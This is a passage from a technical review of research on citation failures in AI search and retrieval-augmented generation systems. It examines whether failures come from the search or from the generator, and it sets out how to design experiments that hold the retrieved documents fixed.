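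Models from the same provider could resemble each other because of either search or generation. Suppose all five providers bought their results from one search engine, but each trained its two models differently, so that one provider's models favoured official pages and another's favoured readable blogs. Providers would then explain nearly all of the variance between models, although search contributed none of it. If the providers instead used the same generator with different search engines, the analysis could give the same percentages. It cannot distinguish these cases because it has no term for search.

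### What a provider's name covers

Besides the search engine, two models from one provider are likely to share much of their training, including whatever taught them when to cite and how to recognize a good source. They may also run under similar hidden instructions. Seo and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, but a provider can add its own text around that prompt. Amani and colleagues showed that such text matters by swapping instructions between OpenAI's models.

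Providers also decide how many results to pass on, how much of each page to include and what to remove first. Anthropic documents that, with recent versions of its *Web search tool*, Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they enter its context window. CiteTrace used an older version without this filter. Anthropic could therefore change what Claude reads and cites without changing the index or ranking.

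The systems also differ in when they choose citations. Tian and colleagues describe Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode as choosing citations while they write, and Claude's as writing from evidence selected beforehand. If that is right, Anthropic's low rate of fidelity failures may be due more to this order than to what its search engine finds. The same search results could produce more fidelity failures in a product that adds citations as it writes.

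*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) says that source selection, answer writing and citation display in closed AI search systems are often "black-box platform decisions". All three are part of the provider effect. Attributing that effect to search would require evidence that the other parts contribute little, which averages by provider cannot supply.

### Two models from the same provider

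Seo and colleagues have a better argument than the variance analysis. They compare the two models from each provider, assuming that both use the same search backend. If so, each pair is a natural experiment, in which only the generator changes without a researcher having arranged it. Any difference in results within a pair would then come from the generator.

| Pair | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Scored citations per answer |
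|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 13.1% / 12.3% | 31.7% / 30.1% | 12.7 / 5.3 |
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 mini | 42.3% / 44.9% | 8.0% / 14.2% | 5.8 / 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 33.1% / 30.0% | 30.1% / 33.5% | 12.7 / 7.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning / non-reasoning | 42.6% / 40.5% | 24.6% / 24.8% | 9.0 / 8.8 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro / Sonar | 18.0% / 34.1% | 31.5% / 30.0% | 6.8 / 11.4 |

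Most differences within pairs are small, so the researchers conclude that the generator has little influence on which sources a system cites. But the comparison works only if both models receive the same documents. Sharing a search engine does not guarantee that, because a generator that writes its own queries affects what the search returns.

Providers' documentation suggests that the generator routinely affects what is retrieved. According to OpenAI, a reasoning model manages the search, examines the results and decides whether to keep searching. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, distinguishes this from a simpler mode in which the user's question goes straight to the search tool. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini could therefore send different queries to the same search engine, stop at different points and read different pages. Comparing them measures the total effect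 of changing the generator, including its effect on which pages are retrieved.

The OpenAI pair also contradicts the strongest version of the researchers' claim. Their appendix says that the retrieval backend alone determines suitability, because it fixes the type of source before the generator receives anything. If so, the two models should have had the same suitability scores, but GPT-5 mini's failure rate was about 1.8 times GPT-5's. Official sources made up 41.8% of GPT-5's citations and 31.2% of GPT-5 mini's, while blogs and social media made up 5.3% and 13.0%. GPT-5 either wrote queries that found better pages or chose better pages from similar results, and in both cases the generator made the difference. However, if OpenAI gives the two models different search tools, comparing them cannot isolate the generator's effect.

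The Perplexity pair shows the largest difference in the table. The reasoning model's fidelity failure rate was 16 percentage points lower, with almost no change in suitability. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning improves how a model uses its sources. But the reasoning model also gave only roughly 8 citations per question, compared with 16 for the other model. Dropping weak citations would lower the failure rate even if the model were no better at reading sources or writing answers.

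Sonar had 122,157 scored citations and about 41,600 fidelity failures, while Sonar Reasoning Pro had 69,411 citations and about 12,500 failures. If the reasoning model had simply kept some of Sonar's citations and deleted the rest, it would have deleted about 52,700, of which about 29,100 (55%) were failures. A filter that removed citations somewhat worse than average could therefore have produced the whole improvement. Nobody knows whether the model did this, but the failure rates alone do not rule it out.

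The two Perplexity models may also differ in more than reasoning. OpenRouter, which resells access to language models, lists Sonar Reasoning Pro as running on DeepSeek R1, with a larger context window. A different underlying model, or more text from each page, could affect fidelity. The xAI pair looks like a cleaner test because, judging by their names, they are the same model with reasoning switched on and off. In that pair, reasoning made fidelity slightly worse.

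### Cited pages and retrieved pages

The suitability score is also limited as evidence about search because it covers only the pages that a system cited. Suppose a search for a question about fever in infants returns five hospital pages and five parenting blogs. If one generator cites only the hospital pages and another cites only the blogs, none of the first generator's citations will be suitability failures and all of the second's will be, even though both received the same results from the same search engine.

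Amani and colleagues found that real generators leave out much of what they receive, including pages that support their claims. Seo and colleagues recorded the citations but not the full search results, so they cannot tell how many suitable pages each model received but did not cite.

The shares of some source types vary widely among the ten models. Blogs and social media range from 5.3% of citations for GPT-5 to 36.2% for Sonar Reasoning Pro, and official sources range from 11.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.8% for GPT-5. These source types matter most for suitability, so the variation weakens the paper's argument that the mix is similarly skewed in all ten models and therefore probably reflects what search engines offer. Company pages do make up a steady 19–24% of citations for every model, but even that could reflect the subjects of the questions or the make-up of the web.

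The suitability score also depends on which pages the generator cites, because the scoring table uses the subject of the cited page, which may differ from the subject of the question. If a model cites two personal blogs for the same medical question, the one that GPT-4o-mini classifies as medical scores 1 and the one it classifies as everyday life scores 4.

### Missing pages and mismatched text

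The 58.3% of addresses that the researchers downloaded were not a random sample. Downloads failed for 67.9% of addresses on forums and question-and-answer sites, often because those sites block automated visitors, compared with 19.6% of addresses on news sites. The researchers also left out PDF files.

The losses also cluster by provider. After further filtering, which mostly removed citations attached to code or tables, the researchers could score about 41% of the citations from each of the two Gemini models, compared with 77% and 81% for the Claude models. Two models from one provider may look alike partly because the same kinds of page are missing for both, and this similarity would appear as a provider effect in the variance analysis.

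If every unscored Anthropic citation was a fidelity failure and every unscored OpenAI citation was faithful, Anthropic's failure rate would rise to 30.2% and OpenAI's would fall to 30.9%, so missing pages alone cannot reverse the fidelity result. They could reverse the suitability result, since Anthropic's failure rate might be as low as 25.1% and OpenAI's as high as 37.6%. That extreme is unlikely because half of OpenAI's unscored citations pointed to files such as PDFs, which were mostly research papers and official documents.

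Seo and colleagues call their failure rates conservative lower bounds because, they reason, the missing forums and blogs would often have been unsuitable. But they acknowledge that the missing PDFs push the measured suitability failure rate up. The overall rates may be too low for some models and too high for others.

Even when a page downloads successfully, its text may differ from what the generator received, because the page has since changed or the system truncated it. The researchers could not compare the two versions for Claude because Anthropic encrypts the text of the search results it returns.

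The sentences the researchers scored were not fully comparable either. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker. If a source supports only the second sentence, the first may count against it. For Anthropic, they list a field called `cited_text` as the unit of citation. Anthropic's documentation describes that field as up to 150 characters of the cited page, with the model's own sentence in a separate field. If the researchers scored `cited_text` itself, they compared a page with a quotation from it, which would make Anthropic's fidelity look better than it was.

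It is unclear whether they did so. They also describe the scored text as the part of the answer that relies on the source. The blood donation example does not settle the question, because its sentence is nearly identical to one in the blog but, at 157 characters, is slightly longer than the field allows. The released dataset should make this easy to check. Until then, the gap between Anthropic and the other providers warrants caution despite its size.

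In the Covid-19 example, the cited page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths. Dividing deaths by infections gives a death rate of 0.63%, so about 99.4% of infected people did survive. GPT-5's figure follows from the page by simple arithmetic, yet it received the lowest fidelity score because the page does not state it. That strictness is defensible, since a reader who follows the link will not find the number. But official sources often publish tables, and a model that cites many of them may do more arithmetic than one that paraphrases blogs.

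Faithful citation may be easier when the source is a blog post that answers the question in plain prose, which might account for some of the apparent trade-off between fidelity and suitability. The published shares of single and joint failures imply that about 24% of citations to unsuitable pages failed on fidelity, compared with about 33% of citations to other pages. The trade-off could therefore appear even if neither search nor generation were worse in one product than in another.

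### A limit that the researchers acknowledge

Seo and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that their framework "does not isolate which pipeline stage (retrieval, generation, or interaction) produces" misleading citations. They also say that the dataset does not support causal claims about retrieval versus generation, and they propose experiments that hold one of the two fixed.

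Other passages claim more than the evidence supports. One is the sentence in the introduction about search infrastructure. The appendix also states, as guidance for practitioners, that the choice of retrieval backend matters more for citation quality than the choice of generator. It adds that improving the generator cannot fix source selection. The abstract makes a weaker claim, referring only to "factors beyond individual model capability". This fits the evidence because such factors can include training methods, instructions and citation format as well as search.

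The same limit applies to studies of a single product. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, to answer 2,109 medical, economic and general questions with claims supported by YouTube videos. They collected 11,943 pairs, each consisting of a claim and a cited video, and used three language models to judge each claim against the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

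The share of unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the subject and the judge. GPT-5.2 was two to three times as strict as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because it rejected claims that overstated the video's content. The other two judges mostly flagged specific details, such as names or dates, that appeared nowhere in the video's text. The spread comes entirely from the choice of judge and subject, because the product and the set of answers stayed the same.

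Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also found that claims were more likely to lack support when they shared few nouns with the video's text or differed in meaning from its transcript. They think the model may have added details from its parametric memory, but a search failure would also fit this pattern. If YouTube search had returned an irrelevant video and the model had cited it anyway, the claim and the transcript would differ in the same way. The researchers accept that they cannot tell whether a video was irrelevant or the model misrepresented a relevant one.

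They did measure one effect of judging a claim against the wrong text. For 1,028 claims, half of which had counted as supported, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the video as well as the transcript. Of the 997 claims with a usable result, 62.6% now counted as supported, a net gain of about 125. Roughly a quarter of the apparent failures in this sample disappeared when the judge could see what was on screen. It would have been wrong to attribute those failures to the search or the generator, because the videos supported the claims.

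### What finished systems can establish

The stage often does not matter to someone choosing between products. A hospital choosing an AI search tool for its staff needs to know how often each tool's citations fail on medical questions, and a comparison of finished systems measures that directly. Repeating the comparison with the same questions and the same judge can also show whether a product improves over time. CiteTrace already describes earlier products, since OpenAI's documentation now refers to GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's to Claude Opus 5.5. Seo and colleagues warn that their rankings could reverse within a quarter.

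Comparing finished systems can also refute some explanations. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini would be hard to explain if a shared search engine determined suitability regardless of the generator. And because Anthropic ranks above OpenAI on fidelity but below it on suitability, no single scale of citation quality can describe the products.

Finally, a failure rate limits how bad either stage can be, because $p$ and $u$ in the formula at the start of this section must each be at least as large as $s$. A citation can be faithful only if the cited page contains the claim. OpenAI's fidelity failure rate was 43.8%, so at least 56.2% of its scored citations must have pointed to a page with adequate evidence, provided that the downloaded copies match what the models read. The corresponding minimum for Anthropic is 87.1%, if the researchers scored the right text, which leaves little room for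 either stage to have performed badly on fidelity. OpenAI's search may have supplied a supporting page for anywhere from little more than half of the sentences to nearly all of them, and someone would have to look at the documents the model received to find out.

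## Labelling failures by stage when the retrieved text is visible

Developers who build their own pipeline can read the documents the generator received. To diagnose a bad answer, they usually check first whether those documents contained the evidence the answer needed. They label the failure as retrieval if the evidence was missing, and as generation if it was there but the answer didn't use it correctly. This takes only one run of the system, because the developer doesn't repair a stage and try again.

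### Counting claims

*RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns this diagnosis into a set of scores. A language model splits the system's answer and a correct reference answer into single claims, then checks each retrieved chunk (a passage cut from a longer document) to see which claims it supports.

In a longer version of the museum example, a visitor asks about opening hours and prices. The reference answer makes four claims: the museum closes on Mondays, it opens at 10, adults pay €8, and children enter free. The search returns four chunks:

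- An old ticket page gives both prices and adds that a ticket includes a tour of the castle, which is no longer true.
- A newspaper article gives the opening time of 10.
- A travel blog reports that the museum opens every day.
- A hotel's website mentions the museum but neither its hours nor its prices.

The system answers with five claims: the museum opens at 10, it opens every day, adults pay €8, a ticket includes the castle tour, and the museum has a free car park. There is no car park, and no chunk mentions one.

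Let $A$ be the claims in the system's answer, $T$ the claims in the reference answer, and $D$ the claims that at least one retrieved chunk supports. A chunk is relevant if it supports any claim in $T$. Let $D_{\text{rel}}$ be the claims that relevant chunks support, and $D_{\text{irr}}$ the claims that irrelevant chunks support.

| Score | Formula | Museum example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | $\lvert T\cap D\rvert \,/\, \lvert T\rvert$ | 3/4: no chunk gives the Monday closing |
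| Context precision | relevant chunks / all chunks | 2/4: the ticket page and the newspaper |
| Context utilisation | $\lvert T\cap D\cap A\rvert \,/\, \lvert T\cap D\rvert$ | 2/3: the answer omits free entry for children |
| Faithfulness | $\lvert A\cap D\rvert \,/\, \lvert A\rvert$ | 4/5: only the car park lacks support |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | $\lvert (A\setminus T)\cap D_{\text{rel}}\rvert \,/\, \lvert A\rvert$ | 1/5: the castle tour |
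| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | $\lvert (A\setminus T)\cap D_{\text{irr}}\rvert \,/\, \lvert A\rvert$ | 1/5: opening every day |
| Hallucination | $\lvert A\setminus (T\cup D)\rvert \,/\, \lvert A\rvert$ | 1/5: the car park |

Claim recall and context precision are meant to describe the retriever, and the other metrics are meant to describe the generator. But the claim that the museum opens every day affects both groups. The generator copied it from the blog, which raises noise sensitivity. The search missed the page with the Monday closing, which lowers claim recall. A more careful generator might have left the claim out, and a better search might have corrected it.

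The scores also don't measure whether the links are correct. A claim counts as faithful if any retrieved chunk supports it, so the system could link the opening time to the hotel's website without changing any score in the table. To find citation failures of this kind, a developer has to repeat the check using only the chunk that the answer cites.

Even the generator's scores depend on the search. Ru and colleagues ran the same generators with an older keyword search and with a stronger search model, which raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5%. With the stronger search, GPT-4's hallucination score fell from 8.7% to 5.7%, but its noise sensitivity to relevant chunks rose from 26.2% to 28.9%. This sensitivity rose for the other three generators too, probably because relevant chunks also contain text irrelevant to the question.

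To validate the framework, the researchers asked people to compare 280 pairs of answers. The framework's scores correlated with people's overall preferences at 0.62, while two human annotators' preferences correlated at 0.70. This is good evidence that the scores measure answer quality, but the comparison didn't test whether they identify the stage that needs repair.

### Answering without enough evidence

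RAGChecker needs a reference answer, which developers rarely have for questions from real users. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that uses only the question and the retrieved text. The text is sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

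The plausible answer does not have to be true. The travel blog is sufficient context for answering whether the museum opens on Mondays, so if a system repeats the blog's claim and links to it, the test gives no reason to call this a retrieval failure. The test is therefore more useful for fidelity failures than for suitability failures.

In 93% of 115 difficult cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched human labels of whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. Checking only whether the text contained the correct answer matched the human labels in 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to label three standard question sets. In one set, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of cases lacked sufficient context.

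Larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, mostly answered correctly when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often made things up or abstained even with sufficient context, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed these failures.

The leading models also answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from parametric memory, but many remained after the researchers removed questions the models could answer without any documents. A model can apparently combine partial evidence with its parametric memory. Insufficient context therefore makes an error more likely but not inevitable. When an error does occur, a better search might have prevented it, and the generator would have avoided it by abstaining.

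Newer models still tend to answer when they should decline. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed one fact in each of a set of questions about recent news and offered "insufficient information to answer" as an option. GPT-5 chose correctly on 19% of the altered questions, compared with 88% of the unaltered ones. Grok 4 did best on the altered questions, with 70%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed the false premise in 78% of cases but chose correctly in only 46%. These products are closed, and the results do not show how often the search had retrieved the text needed to spot the altered fact.

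### Sixteen types of error

Real pipelines have more than two stages. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 16 types across four stages. Chunking cuts documents into passages, retrieval finds candidate passages, reranking selects the best of them, and generation writes the answer. In one chunking error, the system was asked why the Philippines has so many typhoons. A passage explained that "the country" faces the ocean where most typhoons form, but chunking had separated it from the sentence naming the Philippines, so retrieval missed it.

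The researchers built a pipeline with a small open model, Llama 3 8B, as the generator and ran it on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. GPT-4o judged 832 of the answers wrong. The researchers examined 406 of these by hand, confirmed 377 as errors, and labelled each error with the earliest stage that had gone wrong. They did this work themselves because it requires an expert understanding of such pipelines.

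They also built a tool that labels failures automatically. If more than half of the chunks containing the answer reached the generator, the tool assigns the failure to generation. Otherwise, if the reranker discarded any of those chunks, the tool assigns the failure to reranking. If neither condition holds, it lists the key concepts in the question and looks for them in the chunks that contain the answer. It labels the failure as chunking if fewer than 80% of the concepts appear there, and as retrieval otherwise.

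| Tool's label | Humans: chunking | Humans: retrieval | Humans: reranking | Humans: generation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 83 |
| Retrieval | 13 | 85 | 8 | 21 | 127 |
| Reranking | 5 | 12 | 22 | 6 | 45 |
| Generation | 10 | 40 | 10 | 62 | 122 |

The tool agreed with the human labels on the stage in 57.8% of cases, about twice the 28% expected by chance given how often each label occurs. Its accuracy for the 16 specific types was 40.3%.

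Chunking, retrieval and reranking all help determine the text that reaches the generator, so they can be grouped as the retrieval side. The tool and the humans then agree much more often, on 286 of the 377 failures (76%). However, the humans placed 284 failures on the retrieval side, so labelling every failure as retrieval without reading any of them would have matched their labels almost as often as the tool did.

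The tool's generation labels are especially doubtful. Of the 122 failures it assigned to generation, the humans assigned 60 to an earlier stage. The rule about half the chunks may be partly responsible. If an answer requires three chunks and the generator receives only two, the tool still labels the failure as generation.

The distribution of labels also varies with the questions. Both pipelines used the same generator, but the tool assigned 33% of errors to generation on the first dataset and 76% on a second, which has questions about Wikipedia articles that people had already divided into self-contained passages.

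### Correct and faithful citations

Comparing an answer with the retrieved text can show that the text supports a claim, but not that the model took the claim from there. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced it. RAGChecker's faithfulness score, by contrast, measures only support.

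For example, a model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that sentence from memory, and then cite a retrieved page that says the same. The citation is correct but unfaithful. This doesn't harm readers who follow the link, but it matters to anyone trying to repair the system, because retrieving better documents may change which pages the model cites without correcting the errors it writes from memory.

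The researchers looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions with five retrieved passages each and collected the phrases it attached citations to. Most were two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added one of these phrases to a different document, without any fact around it, and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered document for the same phrase, they took this as a sign that it was matching words rather than using evidence.

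When the altered document was chosen at random, the model cited it in 116 (12%) of the 936 cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase. The figure was 55% when the altered document was one the model had previously cited for something else, and 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but had not cited it.

The experiment measured how often a planted phrase attracts a link under the most favourable of three conditions. The paper's summary describes the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but the experiment didn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may have read the fact in the original document and then linked to the wrong one, rather than writing from memory. The researchers acknowledge that their test assumes the added words do not change how the model produces its answer. The prompt may also have encouraged matching, since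 it made the model write an answer without citations first and then a version with them.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the inside of a model to see how it decides to cite. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to open a citation bracket.

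The decision to cite depended largely on whether the document and the question mentioned the same thing. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the internal state at the word "Uganda" between two runs with the same question was enough to switch the citation on or off. The internal state at the answer had less influence than the researchers expected. They suggest that one process writes the answer and a partly separate one decides whether to cite, but they did not trace the first process, so they could not confirm that the two are separate.

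They could, however, change the citations without changing the answers much. Strengthening the components involved by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations and made the answers slightly less accurate. If larger models work similarly, the label "generation" covers two faults that need different repairs: writing an unsupported sentence and attaching the wrong link to a good one. The evidence so far comes from one small model, mostly on prompts with one document. On questions that required several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

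### Labels for commercial products

Researchers studying commercial products have to label failures without seeing the retrieved set. Between 9 and 22 February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC news in six languages. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong. Three language models sorted the errors into eight categories by majority vote.

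The largest category, "retrieval failure", accounted for 38.8% of errors. In these cases, the chatbot found too little relevant content or none. Another 32.7% were "source divergence", where it found a page on the right topic but with different details. The researchers combine the two categories and conclude that retrieval failures drive over 70% of all errors. These percentages are shares of wrong answers, so they do not measure citation failures directly.

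The researchers had the chatbots' answers, with any reasoning and links, but no access to the search systems. Sometimes that is too little to tell which stage failed. GPT-5 was asked how many children were among the victims of a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. It answered five in a single sentence, with a link to *People* magazine's website. The BBC had reported six. The linked page may have said five, or it may have said six and GPT-5 misread it. The paper nevertheless includes this answer among its examples of retrieval and grounding failures.

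Another answer in that group shows that the search had found the right information. The question was about the budget per episode of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*, which the BBC put at less than C$5 million. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned two pages that agreed with the BBC, but chose C$3.6 million based on a third page. The BBC article gives US$3.6 million as the equivalent, so the model probably confused the currencies. A better generator could have answered correctly from the same pages.

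Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not cleanly separate the search pipeline from the model, since the model writes queries and selects sources. They also found that the chatbots' accuracy on North American news fell by 31–46 percentage points without web search. This confirms that the questions required search, but not that better search would have corrected the remaining errors.

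All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. A fixed order of priority decided the label for the other 141. Even if all 141 had been wrongly labelled as retrieval failure or source divergence, correcting them would lower the combined share of those two labels only from 71.5% to 62%. The evidence that all three judges lacked is therefore a bigger concern than their disagreement. The researchers plan to compare the labels with human ones, and advise readers to treat the counts as approximate.

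Expert human reviewers face the same limit. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 legal queries on commercial research tools and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely stated that a source supported a claim. By this standard, the research assistant in Westlaw, a legal database, was accurate for 42% of queries and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

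This definition does not depend on which stage failed, so reviewers can apply it by reading the answer and the cited source. For example, a lawyer can establish that a court decision does not support the tool's statement about it. But the lawyer cannot tell from the answer alone whether the tool also found a decision that supports the statement.

### Labels and causes

A labeller who can see the retrieved text marks the stage that looks wrong in one run. Even if the labeller has complete records, repairing that stage may not fix the failure.

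One reason is that many failures involve more than one fault, and the labelling rule determines which one counts. In the earlier example of 100 failures, labelling each by its earliest faulty stage would put 80 under retrieval and 20 under generation, while labelling by the last faulty stage would put 30 under retrieval and 70 under generation. Neither result shows that repairing either stage would fix the same 40 failures.

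Two examples in the taxonomy by Leung and colleagues show how arbitrary the choice of stage can be. The documents didn't contain an answer to either question, and the system should have said so. When asked where Retail Emporium was listed, it named the New York Stock Exchange because irrelevant passages mentioned New York. The researchers label this a reranking error. When asked how much Green Fields Co. had raised in December 2018, it replied that the company had raised nothing. They label this a generation error. A generator that abstained would have prevented both failures. The automatic tool assigns a failure to generation whenever it finds no chunk containing the answer, so it might well label the first a generation error too.

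They compared three labelling procedures using the same language model and the same set of failures. When the model went through the stages in forward order and stopped at the first error, it agreed with the human labels in 47.5% of cases and did not correctly identify any chunking errors. When it chose from all 16 types at once, it agreed on the stage in 41.1% of cases. The backward procedure reached 57.8%.

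Labels can also hide harm done by irrelevant documents. In *U-NIAH*, Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about a fictional school of magic, so that models could not answer from memory, and added less relevant passages to the retrieved text. Typical errors included omitting facts that were present, inventing others, and doubting the evidence. The usual diagnosis would label these generation failures because the retrieved text contained the necessary evidence. Yet removing the extra passages might fix them without changing the generator.

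Labels are worth using mainly because developers often need only a reasonable place to start. A label requires one saved run, whereas a causal test requires a repaired component and several new runs. Labels can also help while a system is running. Joren and colleagues combined their sufficiency labels with the model's confidence to decide when the model should abstain, which raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2–10%.

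Leung and colleagues used their tool's labels to improve their pipeline, although the labels agreed only modestly with human judgement. Many of the labels pointed to badly cut passages and missed chunks, so the researchers split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the generator. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors labelled as chunking fell from 239 to 88, and those labelled as retrieval fell from 262 to 130.

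With the same generator, errors labelled as generation rose slightly, from 272 to 288, but their share of all errors rose from 33% to 54%. Some answers probably needed both better retrieval and better generation, and were relabelled once retrieval improved. The researchers did not try a better generator on the original passages, and doing so might have fixed as many answers.

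## Holding the retrieved documents fixed and changing the generator

Leung and colleagues improved the passages and kept the same generator. A fixed-retrieval experiment instead gives the same passages to several generators, which shows whether a failed citation would still have failed with a different generator. In the earlier notation, this outcome is $Y(r_0,g_1)$, which cannot be observed in a finished product.

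### How to run the experiment

1. Sample questions from the population of interest, such as medical questions that real users have asked, and fix the sample before seeing any answers.
2. Run a search for each question and store the exact text that would reach a generator, after extraction and truncation, with its titles, dates and addresses.
3. Give every generator the same stored text in the same order, with the same instructions. Number the documents, so that each citation is a choice from a known list.
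4. Switch off live search, because a generator that can search will read documents that the others have not seen.
5. Run every generator several times on every question.
6. Judge each citation against the stored text of the document it points to, without telling the judge which generator wrote the answer.

In the museum example, the stored text would be the home page, which lacks opening hours, and the old travel blog. One generator might cite the home page for the Monday claim, another might cite the blog, and a third might reply that it could not confirm the hours. Since all three received the same two pages, only the generators and chance can explain the difference, and the repeated runs show how much is chance.

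Repeated runs do not make up for a small sample of questions. If two generators get different results on a tenth of the questions, the difference between their failure rates has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 80 questions and about 2 points with 1,000.

### What it estimates

Let $r_i$ be the stored text for question $i$, and let $n$ be the number of questions. The experiment estimates the average effect of replacing generator $g_0$ with $g_1$:

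$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\Pr\big(Y(r_i,g_1)=1\big)-\Pr\big(Y(r_i,g_0)=1\big)\Big]$$

A $\Delta$ of $-0.1$ means ten fewer failures per hundred answers. $\Delta$ is an average of what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect, because the experimenter chose the documents. If the documents came from $g_0$'s own queries, $\Delta$ is also the average natural direct effect. A provider would see that change if it used a new model to write the answers but kept the old one to write the queries.

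Comparisons of finished systems do not show how often the search supplied adequate evidence. When every generator receives the same documents, the share of questions with adequate evidence is also the same, and the experimenter can measure it by reading the stored text. The experimenter can then test how well each generator uses adequate evidence and whether it abstains on the remaining questions.

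Storing the text also lets the judge check each citation against the same wording that the generator read. Seo and colleagues had to download the cited pages afterwards and could not recover many of them. With stored text, later changes to a page cannot make a faithful citation look like a failure. If an answer cites something outside the numbered list, the generator must have supplied that citation itself.

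### Choices that change the result

Generators may favour the documents that appear first in their input. If the best source always comes first, a generator that always cites the first document will appear to select sources well. The experimenter can shuffle the documents into a few orders, use the same orders for every generator, and report how much the results vary with the order.

Models divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) in different ways, so a limit of 8,000 tokens can cut the same page at different points for different models. Cutting the text once, before any model receives it, avoids this.

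The experimenter also has to decide how many misleading documents to include. A list that contains only the right document tests whether a generator can use evidence, while adding similar but wrong documents also tests whether it can pick out the right one, which is closer to what real search results require.

Some models have learned to cite in a particular format, and asking them for a different one may cause errors that their users would never encounter. It can also matter whether a model cites while writing or afterwards. Saxena and colleagues found large differences between the two, but *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to financial questions, found that they did about equally well. If resources allow, an experimenter should therefore repeat the test in a second format and check whether the generators keep their ranking.

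A no-document condition, in which the generators answer the same questions without any retrieved text, measures their parametric memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,104 hard factual questions without documents or search. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6%. If both models later answer correctly when given documents, Gemini could have written many more of its answers from memory than Claude and added the links afterwards. Questions that neither model can answer unaided provide better evidence of how each uses its sources.

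Removing one document at a time is a finer version of this control. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) do this in *ProvenAI* with questions that require facts from several documents. They separately measure whether the answer is correct, whether it cites the right documents, and how much each document influenced it. If the answer stays the same without a document it cited, the model may have relied on its memory or on another document.

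### Automatic scoring

Fixed-retrieval experiments produce far more citations than people can check. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for answers with citations. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), ALCE checks whether the cited passages support the answer by using an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. ALCE reports citation recall, which reflects how much of the answer the citations support, and citation precision, which reflects how many of the citations are useful support.

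The entailment model cannot detect partial support. Suppose a sentence gives the museum's opening time and its ticket price, and cites a page that contains only the time. A person might give the citation half credit, but the entailment model gives it none, so ALCE's precision scores are lower than those given by people. Later methods use general language models as judges, or split each sentence into single claims and check the citations for each claim.

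In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a citation earns 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the total points divided by the number of sentences. If an answer has one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one without a citation, its precision is $1.5/2=0.75$ and its recall is $1.5/3=0.5$.

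### A shared list of passages at TREC

The 2025 retrieval-augmented generation track at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included an "augmented generation" task in which every team started from the same search results. The organisers used an automated process to turn clusters of related search queries into 105 requests of two or three sentences, such as one about athletes' pay, inclusion and the business of sport. For each request, they merged the results of two search models, reranked them with a version of the Qwen3 language model, and gave teams the ranked list of passages. Teams had to write an answer of up to 400 words and cite passages from the list for each sentence.

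Nine teams submitted 25 runs, each consisting of one system's answers to all the requests. Human assessors checked only the first passage cited for each sentence in the answers to 17 requests. Weighted precision ranged from about 0.29 to 0.84. All the systems had the same passages available, so the search cannot explain the gap.

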